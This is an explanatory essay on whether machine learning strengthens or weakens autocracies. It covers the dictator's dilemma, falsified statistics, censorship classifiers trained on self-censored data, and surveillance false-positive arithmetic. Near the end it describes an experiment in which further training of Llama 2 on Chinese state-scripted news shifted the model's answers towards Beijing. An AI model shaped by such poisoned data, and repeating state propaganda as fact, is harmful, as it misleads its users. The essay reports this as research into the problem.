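# Does AI weaken autocracies? The argument from bad feedback and censored data

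## Why autocrats lack good information, and why AI was expected to help

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot vote their rulers out. Since about 2018, political scientists, historians and technologists have argued over how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the rulers of such states. The argument mostly concerns machine learning, in which software learns patterns from large collections of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many writers expect it to make autocrats stronger, because it lets a government watch millions of people and make sense of what they do. A smaller group of political scientists answers that repression spoils the examples the software learns from, and that rulers who rely on the software may magnify their own mistakes. The dispute builds on an older observation that dictators tend to be badly informed.

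### The dictator's dilemma

People who fear a ruler avoid saying anything that might displease him, so the more a ruler represses, the less he can learn about what people and officials really think. In 1998, the economist Ronald Wintrobe named this the dictator's dilemma and concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

East Germany had this problem despite spying on its people on an enormous scale. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept informers throughout society and read private mail. In the city of Erfurt, it opened some 3,000 of the 90,000 letters posted on an average day. Yet *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (Popplewell, 1992) concludes that the Stasi failed to predict the revolution and that its distorted picture of society encouraged the Communist Party to resist reform. On 31 August 1989, ten weeks before the Berlin Wall opened,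 the minister, Erich Mielke, called in his district chiefs to report on the public mood. According to the Stasi Mediathek's archive page on the meeting, *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen*, Mielke interrupted the speakers and then talked for as long as all of them together. He asked one general whether "17 June", a reference to the 1953 uprising, would break out the next day.

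The Stasi did collect bad news. A former officer in its evaluation unit, quoted by Popplewell, recalled that reports came from the broadest sections of the population, but that local and then provincial offices condensed them until headquarters no longer saw the original information. On 16 October Mielke sent a frank report on popular hostility to Egon Krenz, who was about to challenge the party leader, Erich Honecker. The Politburo toppled Honecker the next day, according to the Stasi Mediathek's *Schreiben Mielkes an Krenz mit Information*. Mielke thus passed on frank information once it was useful in a power struggle. Popplewell also blames ideology: even during the revolution, Stasi officers believed that presenting Party policy vigorously would end the discontent. Fear, filtering and dogma all contributed, but this case alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

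Nor does it follow that an ignorant ruler is a weak one. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, built a simple mathematical model to check Wintrobe's conclusion. A ruler sees a public sign of support, such as a cheering crowd, and decides whether to send out the security forces. A popular ruler always gets the cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression. If the ruler's initial belief that he is popular is p, then after the cheers it becomes

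p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is 40%, cheering raises the ruler's confidence to 87% in a mild regime where q is 10%, but to only 43% in a harsh regime where q is 90%. The harsh ruler learns almost nothing from it, so he must either order a crackdown that may be unnecessary or risk being caught unprepared. This happened to Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in 1989, when a crowd that his officials had assembled began to jeer, and he was dead within four days. But a very repressive state can also mobilise its forces easily. In the model, such a state cracks down whatever the crowd does, and the ruler survives without ever finding out what people think. Any argument that bad information weakens autocracies has to account for this result.

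### Citizens who hide their views

Why would a whole population cheer for a government it dislikes? The economist Timur Kuran's answer is preference falsification: saying in public something other than what one privately believes, because honesty is risky. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. A person with private preference x who declares y in public gets

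V = R(y) + N(y | x).

R is the reputational reward for taking that side, which grows with the number of people already on it. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The formula leaves out any hope of changing the government, since one person among millions can't change it. Each person therefore has a tipping point, the size of opposition at which joining becomes worthwhile.

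In a group of ten citizens, one openly opposes the government whatever happens. The second and third will each join once two people are in opposition, the fourth once three are, the fifth once four are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. At first nobody joins the lone dissenter, so anyone counting open opponents would think the other nine were loyal. If a bad week then lowers the second citizen's threshold from two to one, the second joins the first, which brings in the third, and so on until all ten are protesting.

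Kuran's evidence is a series of revolutions that surprised nearly everybody. A CIA study of September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he fled. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would suppress it. *Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) extended the argument to Eastern Europe, where people who hid their dislike of communism misled everyone, including themselves. The theory is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe its proposed cause beforehand. A list of famous surprises also omits the regimes where hidden discontent never led to revolution.

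Rulers know about the problem and try to work around it. Some run opinion polls whose results only officials may see. Communist Czechoslovakia did, and its official bulletin on public opinion reminded poll-takers not to show it even to friends. Such polls still depend on frightened people giving honest answers to strangers. Many people give no answer at all, and this self-censorship, staying silent for fear of punishment, leaves a gap in the record rather than a false statement.

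### Officials who doctor the figures

A ruler also depends on subordinates, who have their own reasons to mislead. During China's Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962, local officials exaggerated the grain harvest to win praise. The central government believed them and took its usual percentage of the reported harvest for the cities, which left farmers with too little to eat. Together with other policies, this caused a famine that killed about thirty million people. In *Juking the Stats?*, Wallace (2014) recounts the episode and asks whether Chinese officials still falsify statistics.

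Officials have a motive to inflate growth in gross domestic product (GDP), because it counts towards their promotion and they supply the figures themselves. To check those figures, Wallace used electricity consumption, which tracks the real economy but attracts little attention. For thirty provinces from 2000 to 2009, he subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth, and compared years when a province changed its governor or party secretary with other years. The gap was about one percentage point wider in the turnover years, after allowing for industrial growth, income and the size of the service sector. Quarterly figures gave a similar result. Wallace grants that a real burst of spending around a turnover could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained after he allowed for services and construction, where such spending would show up.

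It is less clear whether Beijing believes the figures. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable that Wallace quotes, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, said in 2007 that GDP figures were "for reference only". He watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so exaggerating freight or lending costs somebody money. Wallace suggests that inflating the GDP figures may even be a ritual by which local officials show that they understand the unwritten rules. A ruler who knows which numbers are false and where to find better ones has a smaller problem than Mao had.

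Luis Martinez, an economist at the University of Chicago, used satellite records of light at night to measure how much autocracies exaggerate economic growth. Light at night grows with economic activity, and governments can hardly fake it. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), which covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, Martinez found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% becomes reported growth of 2.7%. The gap is larger where the incentive to exaggerate is stronger. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez added that the exaggeration is in the figures for public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can check, and not in those for international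 trade.

The 35% is an average, and it does not show who lied to whom. A government that inflates its growth to impress citizens or lenders may keep accurate figures for itself, in which case the ruler loses no information. Democracies also overstate growth. Chan and co-authors, who also used night lights, found that overstated growth in democracies preceded gains in support for the party in power.

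In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model a "degenerate autocracy", in which a ruler who has repressed opponents has more to fear from losing power and so comes to prefer loyal advisers to competent ones. The advice gets worse, and the ruler ends up in an "informational bubble" where even a disastrous policy meets no informed objection.

### How a classifier learns

Much of the software that governments use for censorship and surveillance consists of classifiers, which sort items into categories, such as posts into "sensitive" and "harmless". To build one, people first label thousands of posts by hand to create the training data. The software turns each post into numbers that record its words and their order, predicts a label, and adjusts its internal weights slightly to reduce the error between its prediction and the human label. It repeats this many times. After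 training, it scores each new post and flags those above a cut-off. A harmless post that it flags is a false positive, and a sensitive one that it misses is a false negative.

A classifier can learn only from the examples it is trained on. Suppose that complaints about a local bank bring a visit from the police, so nobody posts any. In the training data, the bank's name appears only in harmless posts about opening hours, and the classifier learns to treat it as harmless. If the bank fails and thousands of depositors complain at once, the classifier may let their posts through. Officials can label the new posts and retrain the system, but by then the crowd has gathered. Farrell (2023) argues in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that software that learns from what people dare to post in quiet times is poorly suited to what they post in a crisis.

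Collecting more posts of the same kind does not supply the missing information. Interviewing a million frightened people instead of a thousand gives a pollster a more precise measure of what they say, but does not show what they think.

### The case that AI helps autocrats

The best-known statement of the opposite view is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), which treats democracy and dictatorship as rival ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions across many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. Concentration was inefficient with twentieth-century technology because nobody at the centre could process everything fast enough, and Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. He argues that AI solves this processing problem. Machine learning also works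 better with more data, so a government that ignores privacy and pools everything about a billion people will end up with better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. Harari writes that the old handicap of autocracies "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century".

Harari's case is strongest where the data do not depend on anyone's honesty. A government that orders every citizen to hand over DNA and medical records gets data that people's fear does not distort, and Harari expects it to gain an immense advantage in medical research. He also imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that register their blood pressure and brain activity when they look at a picture of Kim Jong Un. Such a device would bypass preference falsification, but it would also have to be trained on examples of people whose real feelings were already known, and frightened people do not provide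 those examples.

The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee summed up the economic version of the idea by saying that data is the new oil and China is the new OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) cites this as an example of how policy circles think: if data is the key resource, a country with more than a billion citizens and weak limits on state surveillance seems bound to win. But unlike oil, which burns the same whoever pumped it, a post differs depending on whether its author wrote freely or with the police in mind.

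Whether AI helps autocracies therefore depends largely on why they were badly informed. Harari blames a shortage of processing power, which AI supplies. Wintrobe and Kuran point to a shortage of honest input, which a faster computer doesn't fix. The Stasi had both problems. Software that could read every local report in full might well have spared headquarters from relying on condensed versions, but it would not have made East Germans tell informers what they really thought.

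### The skeptics

The point about honest input comes mostly from political scientists. Henry Farrell raised it in a 2019 blog post and developed it in the 2022 essay with Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, who wrote the electricity study. Farrell has since said that he wrote the essay out of annoyance with Harari, and that its arguments are "plausibility claims", not findings. Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, independently reached a similar view and tested it on Chinese social media posts. He later worked on the problem with the political scientist Margaret Roberts.

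The argument contains two separate claims. The first is that AI learns badly from repressed societies because censorship and fear distort its training data. The second is that AI makes rulers' errors harder to notice, because its output looks objective and few people in an autocracy dare to contradict it. Either could be true without the other. A ruler may still catch a poor classifier's mistakes by checking its output against something like Li Keqiang's freight figures, or may use an excellent classifier to carry out a foolish policy more efficiently. Neither claim means that AI will bring autocracies down, and the subtitle of the 2022 essay includes the warning that AI "Makes Dictators More Dangerous".

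## The theoretical argument: how machine learning could magnify a ruler's errors

Farrell (2019), in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, argued that bad data and misplaced faith in software make each other worse, and that autocracies are poorly placed to stop this. The post disputed a view then spreading in Washington that mass data collection and machine learning were turning China into an all-efficient state, with the strengths of surveillance adding to those of repression. Farrell suggested that their weaknesses might add up too, but called this "no more than a plausible conjecture".

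### From simplification to a loop

Farrell starts from the political scientist James Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) asks why ambitious government schemes so often do harm. A state can't govern people it can't keep track of, so it sorts them into standard categories and rearranges their lives to fit. It may replace a city that grew up street by street with a grid that is easy to map. Officials then see only what the categories record. If a new plan damages something the categories leave out, they don't notice, and they base the next plan on the same incomplete information. Farrell blames this practice for many of the horrors that the great state bureaucracies committed, and for the stagnation of the late Soviet Union, where everyone pretended things were normal because everyone else did.

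Machine learning also sorts people into categories, although it creates those categories very differently from a traditional bureaucracy, as Farrell and Fourcade (2023) point out in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. It learns from past records, which depend on where officials chose to look. If the police have long watched one ethnic group more closely than others, that group will have more arrests, and software trained on arrests will recommend watching it even more closely. The new arrests then go into the next round of training data.

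In a made-up example, two districts, east and west, have the same amount of crime, but for historical reasons the police send 60 patrols to the east and 40 to the west. Each patrol records one offence, so the records show 60 offences in the east and 40 in the west. After each round, a program moves ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime, so the split becomes 70 to 30, then 80 to 20, then 90 to 10. After four moves, all the patrols are in the east and the west has no recorded crime. Every record is accurate, but the program treats the number of offences found as the number committed.

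The result depends on the rule for allocating patrols, though. If the program divided them in proportion to recorded offences, the split would stay at 60 to 40, and the original mistake would persist without growing. Any count that doesn't depend on patrols would expose the error. For example, burglary victims would phone the police equally often from both districts.

Farrell's argument about autocracies rests on outside checks of this kind. In a democracy, anyone who notices a failure can say so, and people whom the software singles out can campaign against it, although Farrell grants that it is harder to mobilise against an algorithm than against open discrimination. These checks are weak in autocracies and barely exist in the most extreme ones. Subordinates already hesitate to correct a leader whose policy is failing, and the software gives them a second authority to defer to. Suppose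 the leader believes that a minority is disloyal. The police watch the minority, software trained on their reports rates its members as high risks, and the ratings seem to confirm the leader's belief. An official with doubts then has to dispute the ratings as well as the leader's judgment.

*The Skynet That Failed* (2019), a response to Farrell's post, suggests that the software appeals to autocrats partly because machines don't question or disobey orders. But software needs people who can question it. Programmers spend much of their time adjusting programs to a messy, changing world, and somebody has to notice when a category no longer means what it used to. If the regime has fixed the categories for political reasons, there may be nobody free to point that out.

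Farrell expects two kinds of disaster, which would make the regime "both more radically monstrous and more radically unstable". Self-reinforcing bias would worsen the persecution of out-groups, which the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, were already suffering. Ordinary planning errors would also accumulate unnoticed. A ruined harvest is hard to miss, but a scoring system could send investment to the wrong towns for years.

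Those two don't obviously go together. A reader signing as Ben objected in the comments that Farrell was using "bias" in two senses. A biased system may be wrong about the facts, which leads to bad decisions and could weaken a regime. Or it may have found a real pattern and applied it unjustly. Ben asked why an autocrat would see a threat if one ethnic group really did produce more dissidents and the software led the police to repress that group even harder. The objection seems right, though limited. The persecution of a small minority can be a catastrophe for its members and do the ruler very little harm. In the two-district example, the police chief has a problem only if somebody is plotting in the west. So Farrell's prediction of hidden planning errors supports the claim that AI weakens autocracies better than his prediction of persecution does.

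Farrell also told readers to be sceptical of any account built on a single theory. A large state is not one actor, and he suggested asking how ministries and provinces might use machine learning in their struggles with one another. Such rivalry might expose some errors that a united bureaucracy would leave hidden, or give each side another reason to falsify its data.

### "Spirals of Delusion"

The 2022 essay by Farrell and colleagues widens the argument by treating governments as feedback systems. YouTube's recommendation algorithm predicts which video will keep a viewer watching, checks whether the prediction was right, and adjusts. A government does something similar when it adopts a policy and then tries to find out whether it worked. In democracies, people can say that a policy has failed without going to prison for it. Voters pass judgement at elections, opposition parties and journalists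 publicise mistakes, and new groups organise around new problems. This feedback is imperfect, because voters punish governments for things beyond their control, oppositions exaggerate, and some media would rather entertain than inform.

Autocracies mostly lack the signals that would reveal a mistake, so their errors last. New technology doesn't necessarily help, because the officials who are supposed to use it may have reasons not to. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease outbreaks. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities didn't use it. They punished Li Wenliang, the doctor who had reported a SARS-like illness, and kept announcing that there were "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over.

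The essay describes a different danger for democracies than for autocracies, mainly that AI will drown out real opinions with fake ones. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, could write 20,000 different comments on a proposed regulation in the style of swing voters, and officials would struggle to tell that no voter had written any of them. Farrell and his co-authors are more skeptical that algorithms can control people's minds. Technology firms have spent enormous sums trying to make customers prefer one product to a nearly identical one, with modest results, and political convictions are probably harder to change.

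In autocracies, the harm is harder to see. The leader's ideology influences what officials use the software for, what they tell it to optimise and how they read the results, so the output tends to confirm the leader's prejudices. Software that deletes complaints automatically also deprives the leadership of information. The essay cites a 2013 study which speculated that China had been slow to remove online complaints because the leadership learned from them, which a more efficient filter would prevent. Propaganda causes a similar problem. A government that fills its own social media with fake opinions can divide its opponents, but it then has more trouble working out what the public believes, and may think that people like a policy they hate.

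The essay's most relevant Chinese evidence for this is Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi had presented as a triumph of big data and AI. Some officials met their targets by pushing villagers out of their homes and into city apartments, where they fell back into poverty. That is bad feedback, but it came from officials gaming a target, which they did long before machine learning. Xi also found out, and publicly wondered whether "uniform quantitative targets" were a good idea. For the further claim that software makes such errors feed on themselves, the essay relies on American examples, such as an Amazon recruiting program that was trained on recruiters' past decisions and learned to discriminate against women's résumés. It is reasonable to expect worse where nobody can complain, but the essay has no case of an autocracy in which this demonstrably happened. Farrell fairly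 called its arguments "plausibility claims" in 2023.

The essay warns that even if the argument is right, it is not good news for democracies, because a government that misreads its own society can also misread its neighbours. Farrell and his co-authors think that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine after misjudging both Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army. That mistake did not require AI, and in Egorov and Sonin's model, repression and loyal but incompetent advisers are enough to produce the same kind of blunder. The fear is that AI will make such blunders more common, for example by amplifying nationalist biases and strengthening factions that want to seize territory. *The Skynet That Failed* expresses a similar worry about military crises between China and the West, but admits that it argues from conjecture and first principles.

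The essay therefore advises Western governments not to make the problem worse by feeding false data into autocracies' systems, though they might be tempted to. Bad data could leak back into democracies, and a deluded government's decisions would harm its own citizens and people abroad. A ruler who can't foresee the consequences of his actions may lose power sooner, but he may also do great damage first. The essay favors international rules on the risks that all governments share.

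### The arithmetic of rare targets

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe a statistical problem that would remain even if none of the data were distorted. A surveillance system gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to choose the score above which the police act. The lower that cut-off, the more of the regime's real opponents the police catch, but the more innocent people they harass, who then resent it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect regimes to alternate between tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it abruptly after a backlash, as China did when it dropped most of its COVID restrictions after the protests of 2022.

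The dilemma is sharpest when real opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99% accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.999% of people. If the system is instead 99% accurate on threats and innocents separately, it finds nearly all ten threats but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat.

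More generally, if p is the share of real threats in the population, s the share of them that the system catches, and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flagged people who are real threats is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, f has to be tiny as well, or the false positives swamp everything else.

Better AI might make f, the false-positive rate, much smaller. If it were 0.01% instead of 1% in the same example, the system would still find about ten threats but would wrongly flag about 100 people instead of 10,000. About one flagged person in eleven would be a real threat, and a police force can easily look into 110 people. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." The formula does stay the same, but its result depends on f, which better AI might reduce. There would still be some errors,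 and somebody would still have to choose a cut-off, but that doesn't mean the problem would stay as serious as it was.

The regime could lower the false-positive rate by raising the cut-off on its existing system, but it would then miss more threats, perhaps seven of the ten. To lower the rate without missing more threats, it needs a system that better distinguishes threats from everyone else. Building one normally takes many examples of real threats, but there are only ten in a million people, all trying not to be noticed. Missing data is therefore a problem here too, and it may limit accuracy more than the arithmetic does.

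In a population of 1.4 billion, roughly China's, a 1% error rate would mean about 14 million people wrongly flagged, and a 0.01% rate about 140,000. Human reviewers could catch many of these errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that this gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive. If an officer needed an hour to clear each false alarm, the 10,000 alarms in the city of a million would keep 1,250 officers busy for an eight-hour day. A regime could manage that once a year without much trouble, but it would need those officers permanently if the system produced as many new alarms every day.

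But a police state can search a list of suspects instead of the whole population. If a watch list has 1,000 former protesters and 100 of them are organising again, a system with the original 99% accuracy finds 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags nine of the other 900. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for jobs like this, such as recognising people whose pictures are already on file or sorting leads for human officers. Their argument applies to finding unknown opponents among millions of ordinary citizens. A regime that already knows most of its opponents can avoid much of this problem, though new opponents will still surprise it.

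They give two further reasons why better AI won't remove the dilemma. One is that citizens adapt. Once the police start acting on a particular keyword or pattern of movement, people avoid it. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dissidents invent new slang, leave their phones at home or go back to meeting in person, and a model trained on last month's behaviour goes out of date. A regime with better software can retrain it faster, but no software can analyse a conversation that left no record. But people who are afraid to use their phones will find it much harder to organise a large protest, so the regime gains something even from surveillance that they evade.

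The other reason is that officials falsify the inputs. Local officials have a motive to suppress alerts when the leadership wants stability and to inflate them when it wants vigilance. Private vendors exaggerate how reliable their systems are. More accurate software does not correct numbers that were false before they reached it, and its output may look so precise that leaders trust it more than they should. This objection is strongest for data that officials enter themselves, since they have careers to protect, and weaker for data that cameras record automatically.

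### How many false alarms can a regime afford?

The calibration dilemma exists only if false positives harm the regime. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Truex discussed this with Margaret Roberts and with Jennifer Pan, a Stanford professor who studies political communication in China. Pan said that Chinese officials have incentives to tolerate many false positives in order to avoid any false negatives, even if that means mass internment. An official with those incentives can easily choose a low cut-off and accept the additional false positives.

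According to Pan, whether the public then turns against the regime depends on how many people suffer and how badly. The COVID lockdowns provoked protests because they disrupted daily life for a large part of the population. The 10,000 people wrongly flagged in the example above are 1% of the city. If the other 99% mostly notice less street crime, Pan doubts there will be much backlash. There would presumably be even less if the 1% belonged to a minority whom the majority rarely meets, so again the persecution that Farrell feared need not make a regime unstable.

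Roberts raised the most awkward point for Anastasopoulos and Lian, which is that more accurate surveillance may cause less backlash, and this could make surveillance stronger. In the example, the number of innocent people with a grievance falls from 10,000 to 100. Pan was less sure that better AI would mean fewer false positives, and officials who fear missing a single opponent might well use the improvement to find the last few rather than to spare the innocent. But that would be the regime's choice, and it would have better options than before.

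People may also resent surveillance even if it never flags them. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that citizens who know the state is watching and censoring them can lose trust in its institutions, and that lower trust goes with more protest. They conclude only that AI has failed to give established autocracies total control, not that it has weakened them.

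Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that surveillance can keep people obedient through fear even when it works badly, as long as they believe it works. They call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes, and cite research showing that people who watch an algorithm err become less willing to rely on it. But people can ignore a computer's advice without being punished, while defying police who act on that advice is dangerous. Someone who has seen a neighbour arrested by mistake may well decide that the system is unreliable and still become more careful, because even innocent behaviour no longer guarantees safety.

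People ultimately fear coercion by the police, which a classifier cannot do. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that autocrats still depend on people to carry out coercion, who can shirk, defect or disobey.

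## Experiments and model tests: what censored data does to AI

Farrell and his co-authors argued mostly by analogy, but researchers can test whether censored data makes AI worse. Eddie Yang did so with Chinese social media posts in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* (2023). Yang's main claim is that the more repression there is, the less useful information the training data contain, and the worse AI performs as a censor. Yang keeps this claim in a later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025), and now calls the problem the authoritarian data problem. The term also covers the effects of censorship and propaganda on AI in democracies, which Yang and others have tested on large language models.

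### Yang's censorship experiment

Yang needed posts by people who were not afraid to speak, and a censor's judgment of each post. Yang used about ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They date from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, according to Cory Doctorow's description of the paper in Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (2023). Yang therefore treated them as a record of what people say when they can speak freely. For the judgments, Yang used a Chinese social media company's own model, which scores posts for political sensitivity. Farrell does not know how Yang obtained it.

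Yang then simulated a country where people were more afraid by removing sensitive posts from the data, to represent self-censorship, and replacing them with loyal ones, to represent preference falsification. As Yang increased both, the AI became less accurate at identifying what the censors would block. Its accuracy fell further in a simulated crisis, where people stop hiding their views.

Yang's abstracts and the accounts by Farrell and Doctorow don't give the size of these falls, and the size matters. A censor that went from catching 95% of sensitive posts to catching 93% would still work well, but one that dropped to 50% would be close to useless when the regime needs it most.

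The larger fall in accuracy during a crisis could also occur simply because more posts are sensitive. Suppose a classifier misses half of all sensitive posts and never flags a harmless one. On a quiet day, when 1% of posts are sensitive, it gets 99.5% of posts right. In a crisis, when 30% are sensitive, it gets 85% right, even though it still catches half of the sensitive posts. Yang's explanation is that the classifier does get worse at recognising sensitive posts, because people start writing things that were missing from its training data. Comparing the share of sensitive posts it catches in quiet periods and in crises would distinguish the two explanations.

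Yang wrote in the 2023 abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), that people "reveal their true preferences" in a crisis. A commenter on Farrell's post, steven t johnson, objected that this principle is not generally accepted. Kuran's theory also gives a reason to doubt it. Once most people have joined the opposition, opponents get the reputational reward, and the government's remaining supporters have to start pretending. The 2025 abstract omits the phrase. The experiment doesn't depend on this claim, since a classifier will do poorly on unfamiliar posts whether or not the people who wrote them are sincere.

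The benchmark may lead the experiment to understate what repression does, because Weibo users in early 2020 had already lived under censorship for years and some were surely holding back. Yang also used the company's model to decide which posts were sensitive, even though the firm that built it operates in a heavily censored country. Either the firm somehow got round the shortage of data, or the model is poor and "accuracy" in the experiment partly means agreement with a flawed censor.

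A firm can partly work around the shortage. A platform can keep copies of the posts it deletes and use them for training, so the censor still has access to posts that other citizens can no longer see. Staff can also write examples of what they want the software to catch. But the firm cannot recover posts that people decided not to write.

### A poor censor and a misinformed ruler

In two abstracts, Yang claims only that AI becomes worse at censorship. Doctorow also reports that its summaries of public feeling become less accurate, which is closer to what Farrell and his co-authors feared. The two failures can have opposite effects on what a ruler knows. If thousands of angry posts get past the filter, the regime has lost control of public discussion, but its officials can read what people are angry about. If the same software also writes the leader's daily report on public opinion and classifies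 those posts as harmless, the leader may not learn about the anger until people are protesting in the street.

It is also unclear how much the regime depends on such software. Yang's experiment shows a weakness in one tool, which isn't enough to show that the government is weaker. Another commenter on Farrell's post, LFC, pointed out that the Chinese government has relied on local officials and informants since 1949, and argued that it doesn't need especially good data on what people think. That fits the model by Gehlbach and his co-authors, in which a harsh enough ruler survives without good information.

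### Repairing the data with foreign posts

According to Farrell, adding even a very large amount of censored data brought only negligible improvement in Yang's simulations.

Whether more data helps depends on which posts are missing. Suppose 1,000 people would write angry posts if they felt free, and fear silences nine in ten of them at random. That leaves 100 angry posts. A collection ten times as large would contain 1,000, which would mostly repair the damage. But fear doesn't silence people at random. If nobody dares to write that the leader should resign, ten times as many posts still contain no examples of it. Preference falsification is even harder to fix with more data. If nine in ten angry people write that they support the lockdown, the larger collection has the same proportion of false praise, and the classifier only becomes more confident that posts about the lockdown are harmless.

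Posts from a place where people are less afraid can supply what censored data lacks. Yang added Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects, which let the classifier learn from the kind of language that people avoid on Weibo, and it improved significantly. One of Farrell's commenters was reminded of an old joke in which communism conquers the world but the Soviets leave Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost.

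Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is less impressed. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), he calls foreign data "only partially useful" and writes that adding it did not offset the bias in academic simulations. Both he and Farrell, who says foreign posts help a lot, are right because they are making different comparisons. Doctorow reports both results from Yang's paper. The classifier did much better with the Twitter posts than with Weibo posts alone, but it remained far less accurate than the same model trained on the full uncensored collection. To illustrate with invented figures, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75% is a large improvement but still far short of 95%.

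Law gives a plausible reason for the remaining gap. People who criticise the government on Weibo use puns, homophones and euphemisms, while people on Twitter can criticise it openly. A classifier trained on plain criticism may not recognise the coded kind. A regime can't easily hire foreigners to write coded examples either, because understanding the slang takes deep cultural familiarity. Law therefore advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give the censors examples of the wordplay common at home.

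That advice protects one kind of speech but harms another. Plain criticism on Twitter helped Yang's classifier, and people in China also write plainly when they are angry enough.

### Data flows in both directions

The idea for the experiment comes from a study of encyclopedias that Yang and Margaret Roberts published in 2021. Chinese-language Wikipedia is blocked in China, where people use Baidu Baike, which follows the government's rules. Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained on each encyclopedia. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The two encyclopedias produced quite different associations for concepts such as democracy, freedom and collective action. These differences came from the text, without anyone programming in a political opinion, and they could carry over into other software that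 used the embeddings.

*Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that the censored encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, is also about twenty times the size of Chinese-language Wikipedia, with over 27 million entries compared with 1.3 million. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a developer anywhere who wants a lot of Chinese text will mostly collect text that the Chinese government has filtered. Yang found that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more in Chinese than in English when asked why he was a great leader.

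*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) combines this with the censorship result. Censorship and propaganda in autocracies can influence the output of AI built in democracies, while data from democracies helps autocracies build AI for repression. The abstract ends by calling for more research. The Journal of Democracy's page on Eddie Yang gives a more combative summary, in which "autocracies have the advantage" because they take in valuable data and give out tainted data.

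That is a fair description of the exchange of data, but it doesn't show that autocracies come out ahead overall. They need foreign data because repression has damaged their own, and the foreign data only partly makes up for the damage. Uncensored text also brings in ideas that the regime has spent years keeping out, and Yang notes that China banned ChatGPT, fearing it would open a hole in the country's internet controls. Yang gets the balance about right in the abstract of the 2024 dissertation *Automating Autocracy*, writing that authoritarian politics can "enhance but also constrain" the usefulness of AI for repression.

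The strongest evidence that an autocracy's state media can influence AI in democracies is a paper in *Nature*, *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). They took Llama 2 13B, a model from the American company Meta that had seen almost no Chinese state media, and trained it further on news scripted by the Chinese state. For comparison, they trained other versions on state-controlled news that the state had not scripted and on general web text. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the models' answers.

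According to Fortune (2026), after training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave answers more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. After 64,000 examples, the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy. The original model's answer was yes. The retrained one described China as democratic and mentioned the Communist Party's concept of "people's democracy".

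This is a real experiment, in which the researchers changed the training data and found that the answers changed. It shows that a fairly small amount of propaganda can shift a model's answers. However, the articles came last in this model's training, when they might have had the most influence, and in a commercial model they would be mixed with vastly more text of other kinds. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because those companies disclose little about their training. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, a study from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, Amed and Knockel (2025) similarly warn that models trained on censored text are more likely to produce output that agrees with the state.

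These results mostly count against the claim that AI weakens autocracies. Models that repeat a government's propaganda help it spread its version of events abroad without extra effort. They would hurt the regime only if its own officials relied on them to learn what is happening in the country and got the propaganda back as analysis.

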